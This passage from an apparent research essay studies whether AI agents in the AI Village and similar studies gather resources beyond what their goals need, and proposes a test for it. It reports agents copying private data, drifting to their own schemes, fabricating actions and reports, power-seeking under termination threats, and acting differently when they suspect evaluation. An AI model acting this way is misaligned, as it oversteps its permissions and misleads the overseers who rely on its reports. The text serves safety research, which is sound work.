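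GPT-5.6 Sol was used in both settings. In the July incident, agents running on it copied some private data from Hugging Face. In the Village, the same model turned down a loan and most requests from colleagues. The model's character alone can't explain both behaviors, though the Village's Sol also had safeguards and months of its own cautious notes.

Every Village model has been trained, usually in part by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and the training process strengthens whatever earns a high score. The Village has no grader for the agents' current work. In a separate study on its alignment blog, OpenAI compared how strongly a model followed the preferences of different authorities during this kind of training. The model became more responsive to the grader's preferences, while its response to the other authorities changed comparatively little. If Village models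 changed in the same way, they might well behave differently once a grader appeared, as staff suspect.

Still, more reinforcement learning doesn't always produce more talk of power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested the small open model OLMo-3 at 16 points in its training, using 76 prompts on subjects such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second model judged whether each answer contained the reasoning that Bostrom's thesis predicts. The share of answers that did rose from 25% before preference training to 38% after it and 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end.

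This result comes from written answers, and an agent with real access may act differently. Two judging models agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak. The researchers also limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), so later versions may have scored lower partly because their reasoning was longer and reached the limit. But the fall suggests that it matters what training rewards. OLMo-3's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, whereas OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

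Sage could test the hypothesis by telling some agents that their results will decide whether they stay in the Village, but a threat in a prompt may be too weak. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models maintain a Linux computer, and ran each model with and without a warning that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. A judging model flagged power-seeking in 1% of tasks with this warning alone and in 2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the warning by going back to repair earlier failures, and openly said why. A proper test of the reward hypothesis would probably require training copies of a model on Village goals, with and without a reward for success.

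Village staff also say they have not seen agents abandon their goals to pursue instrumental goals for the collective, as some of OpenAI's agents did. They have seen agents drift towards their own projects, such as when DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to recruit others to its schemes. They add that they may have missed cases in the Village data.

### What the Village record leaves out

That caveat matters because, as Binksmith acknowledges, the small team can report only a fraction of what happens and misses much of the rest. Staff also tend to publish what is surprising or funny. They would be less likely to write about an agent that kept a useful login for eight months, though that might be better evidence of accumulation than a million field notes. The comparison with OpenAI's agents is also selective, because staff already knew about the incident when they looked for Village episodes that matched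 it.

The Village has no control group, and a new goal often comes with new models, longer hours or different rules. The Village also normally runs only one copy of each model, with one set of notes, so nobody can tell whether another copy would have defaulted on the same loan. Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs, meaning they show what agents can do but not how often they do it.

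Existence proofs are weak evidence that something doesn't happen. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of gathering to excess in some situation, about the rate of shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. The chance that none of 27 agents does so is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. Village agents also copy each other, so 27 of them provide less information than 27 independent trials.

Spectators make it hard to interpret the successes. Many of the people who gave money, bought shirts or read newsletters were already following the Village, so an agent could gain an audience without being good at finding one or wanting it much. Spectators also offered agents some resources, including the mana loan, without being asked.

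The written record also has gaps. The model-written summaries could miss an account that an agent opened during a computer session without mentioning it in the chat. The agents' own notes are no more reliable, as o3's imaginary mailing list showed.

Deliberate concealment seems rare, but the evidence is limited. Tekofsky's 2025 review found 64 cases where an agent announced a fabrication in its reasoning, including made-up web addresses and actions the agent never took. A search for stated intentions would miss the false claims in the Claude agents' emails that autumn, and it could also miss an agent that hid an account without saying why.

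Agents may also behave better because they think someone is watching. By late 2025 they often assumed that they were in training or an evaluation, and Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning gave the date as a day "in this simulation". Such an agent might avoid taking things to pass the test, or take them freely because it thinks no real person will lose anything. *Instrumental Choices* offers a little reassurance, as it found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 runs, though it had no way to detect suspicion that a model didn't express.

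Some readers of Kokotajlo's funding pitch objected that the Village is essentially a benchmark of capabilities and might help companies improve their agents. The objection is partly right as a criticism of the evidence on accumulation, because follower counts and shop profits depend heavily on skill. A low total therefore reveals little about what an agent wanted. Choices that require hardly any skill are better evidence of that. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have accepted a link from a colleague, and GPT-5.6 Luna could have written to an agent that it was free to contact.

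Even easy choices can mislead if the surroundings push the agent toward one option. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) warn that conflicting instructions and unintended nudges can produce behaviour that looks interesting but comes from the test itself. The Village's automatic prompts to idle agents are nudges of this kind.

### Measuring excess

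A test for excess needs to compare what an agent has with what its goal requires. For each resource r at time t:

excess(r, t) = H(r, t) − N(r, t)

H is the amount the agent holds, and N is the least the goal requires at that point. A result of zero means the agent has just enough, and a negative result means it has too little. Researchers should calculate this separately for each resource, since three accounts and Ṁ400 can't be meaningfully added together. They should also list debts beside holdings, because a loan raises H without making the agent richer.

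The difficult part of the test is estimating N, the minimum the agent needs. N has no upper limit when the goal is open-ended, such as maximising mana, so the test needs a goal that can be completed. Researchers could then run the task several times with instructions to use as little as possible, and take the smallest amount that was enough to succeed as their estimate of N. They should set a margin in advance, because an agent that is unsure of its bets may sensibly hold slightly more than the minimum.

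*SysAdmin* is a precedent for this approach. Azarm and colleagues defined the least access each task required and looked for agents that took more. Their judging model flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers rejected 11 of these flags. The corrected rate of flagged tasks ranged from 0% to 5.6% across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but some of its apparent power-seeking was confusion. It saw a list of future tasks and started on them without instructions.

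The results show how often an agent exceeded the minimum, but not by how much. The runs were also brief, at ten short tasks each. Azarm and colleagues recommend tests lasting days or weeks, which would give small gains time to build up, and the Village already runs for that long.

### A hypothetical test with Ṁ1,000

In a hypothetical test, an agent starts with one Manifold account holding Ṁ500 in cash. Staff ask it to bring the balance to Ṁ1,000 and leave that amount there. After it succeeds, they give it five days with no assigned goal. Researchers take an inventory at the start, when the agent reaches the target, and after the five days.

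| Resource | Least the goal needs | At the start | At the target | Five days later | Final excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash (Ṁ) | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 400 |
| Accounts on prediction markets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Traders who have offered loans | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Perhaps Ṁ150 of the final Ṁ400 came from bets the agent placed before it reached the target, which paid out later without further effort. If so, the other Ṁ250 came from new bets, so the agent pursued that part. It also made the effort to open two more accounts. The loan offers are left over from its pursuit of the goal, and they are weak evidence about the agent unless it goes back to the traders.

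Researchers would also need a copy of the agent with the same model, notes, account and Ṁ500, but a goal that requires no money, such as writing 20 summaries of forecasting questions. Neither copy's notes should mention an earlier money goal. The second copy starts with an excess of Ṁ500 that it did nothing to get, so researchers should compare how much each copy's excess changes during the five free days.

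Partway through those days, staff tell both copies that their accounts will close at the end and that no later goal will use mana. An agent that was saving for a future goal then has no reason to keep saving.

| Copy with the money goal | Copy without it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at Ṁ1,000 | Leaves its mana alone | Instrumental gathering |
| Continues until it hears about the closure | Leaves its mana alone | Instrumental gathering for a possible later goal |
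| Continues after it hears | Leaves its mana alone | A habit left over from the goal |
| Continues after it hears | Gathers mana too, and continues | Possibly intrinsic gathering |

Even the last result would have another explanation. Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than a million field notes that brought it nothing, so an agent may like making numbers go up. To check this, researchers could give both copies a counter that they can raise just as easily but can't spend. If they raise the counter as eagerly as the mana, they probably don't care about money in particular. If they prefer mana, and get it by giving up time on a project they chose themselves, the case for an intrinsic drive is much stronger.

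Researchers would need more than one pair of copies. If 5% of agents gathered to excess, they would need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and many more to compare models. They would also have to keep the copies apart, because heavy trading by one agent could spread to the rest.

### What researchers can do with the existing transcripts

The Village's research dataset is detailed enough for a before-and-after inventory, though it can't provide matched copies. AI Digest reports about 37,000 computer sessions, 123,000 chat messages and 45 goals for the whole Village, with each goal's start and end dates. A researcher could list the accounts in an agent's notes before a goal, confirm them in screenshots, and check whether the agent used them after the goal ended. The same records could show how agents responded when staff refused a request, and whether any of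 them gathered access for the group, as OpenAI's agents did.

Researchers have to apply for access and agree not to train AI systems on the data without permission. The files leave out the exact prompts, which staff may release separately to vetted researchers. AI Digest has also removed the passwords and access tokens it found. A balance on an outside site will normally appear only if the agent looked at it or mentioned it, so some inventories will have gaps.

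Researchers could start with 6 November 2026, when the individual goals ended and more than 20 agents lost their assigned reasons to gather things but kept their notes and accounts. They could count the bets that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol placed in the following weeks and compare them with any trading by agents that never had a mana goal. They would need to exclude the automatic daily bet that Opus had set up, because it could have kept running even if Opus no longer wanted mana.
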